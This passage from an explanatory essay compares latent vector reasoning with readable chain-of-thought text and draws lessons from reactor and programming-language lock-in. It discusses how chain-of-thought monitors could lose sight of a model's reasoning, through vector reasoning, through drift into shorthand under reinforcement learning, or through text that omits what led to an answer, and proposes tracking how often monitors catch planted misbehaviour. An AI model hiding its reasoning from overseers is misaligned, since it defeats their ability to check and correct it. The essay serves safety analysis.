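Vectors did better than text on the puzzles, probably because one vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while text commits the model to one. They did worse on mathematics. They needed only about a third as many steps in both tasks, so the method could save a lot of computing if the same ratio held in large models.

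Training is the main obstacle. Each vector depends on the one before, so the developer has to calculate them in order and loses some of the parallel processing that made transformers suit GPUs. In February 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues described a different approach, in which the model runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes each token. They trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters this way, and it did better on reasoning tasks when it repeated the block more times. Their model was a more serious test than GPT-2, but it was still far smaller than leading models.

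Text has practical advantages besides safety. Developers can pre-train on human writing that already contains reasoning, find errors by reading the model's steps, and use existing software for reinforcement learning. As of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* still describes reasoning systems as writing out their steps. But companies do not publish every detail of their designs, so outsiders might not notice a change immediately.

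A large improvement in accuracy or cost at full scale would probably lead developers to choose vectors, especially if one company adopted them and its competitors felt they had to follow. Customers or regulators could prevent this by requiring reasoning that a monitor can read. In July 2025, researchers from several leading companies and institutes called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and urged developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is and to consider this when designing models.

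Developers could also lose readable reasoning without deciding to give it up. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so a model's text may drift into shorthand that helps the model but means little to a reader. Even clear text may leave out what led to an answer. Here the easier design to monitor already leads, so the task is to keep it competitive, which is much easier than reviving a design that has lost.

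### Signs that a choice is closing

Developers and governments can notice that a choice is closing before it has closed. In earlier cases, several changes accompanied or followed the loss of alternatives, and people could watch for the same changes in AI.

| Sign | Earlier example | What to watch in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers choose the leading design although they have nothing to replace | Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh all chose pressurised-water reactors | The design that new companies use for their first large model |
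| Backers of a working alternative give it up | France abandoned gas-graphite reactors in 1969 | Whether companies with good hybrid or diffusion models stop developing them |
| Rules assume the leading design | Safety rules about core meltdown do not fit gas-cooled reactors | Mandatory tests that only a language model can take |
| Other products depend on a design's weakness | Programs relied on C's unchecked access to memory | Chips, software or products that work only with one architecture or one kind of reasoning |

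None of these signs is conclusive alone, because newcomers also copy a design when it is the best one. A more direct measure is how much better a rival would have to be before developers switched. In Arthur's model, this threshold rises with every adoption of the leader. Researchers could, for example, ask developers each year how large a saving in training cost would persuade them to change architecture. If the typical answer rose from 10% to 50% while the rival's test results stayed equally good, the choice would be getting harder to influence for reasons other than merit.

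The equivalent measure for readable reasoning is how much accuracy or speed a developer loses by keeping it. Companies could publish that figure for each new model, along with how often a monitor catches planted misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. If the loss in performance grew, it would be a sign that competition may soon push developers to replace text with vectors. A falling detection rate would mean the text was becoming less useful for safety, even if every model still produced it.
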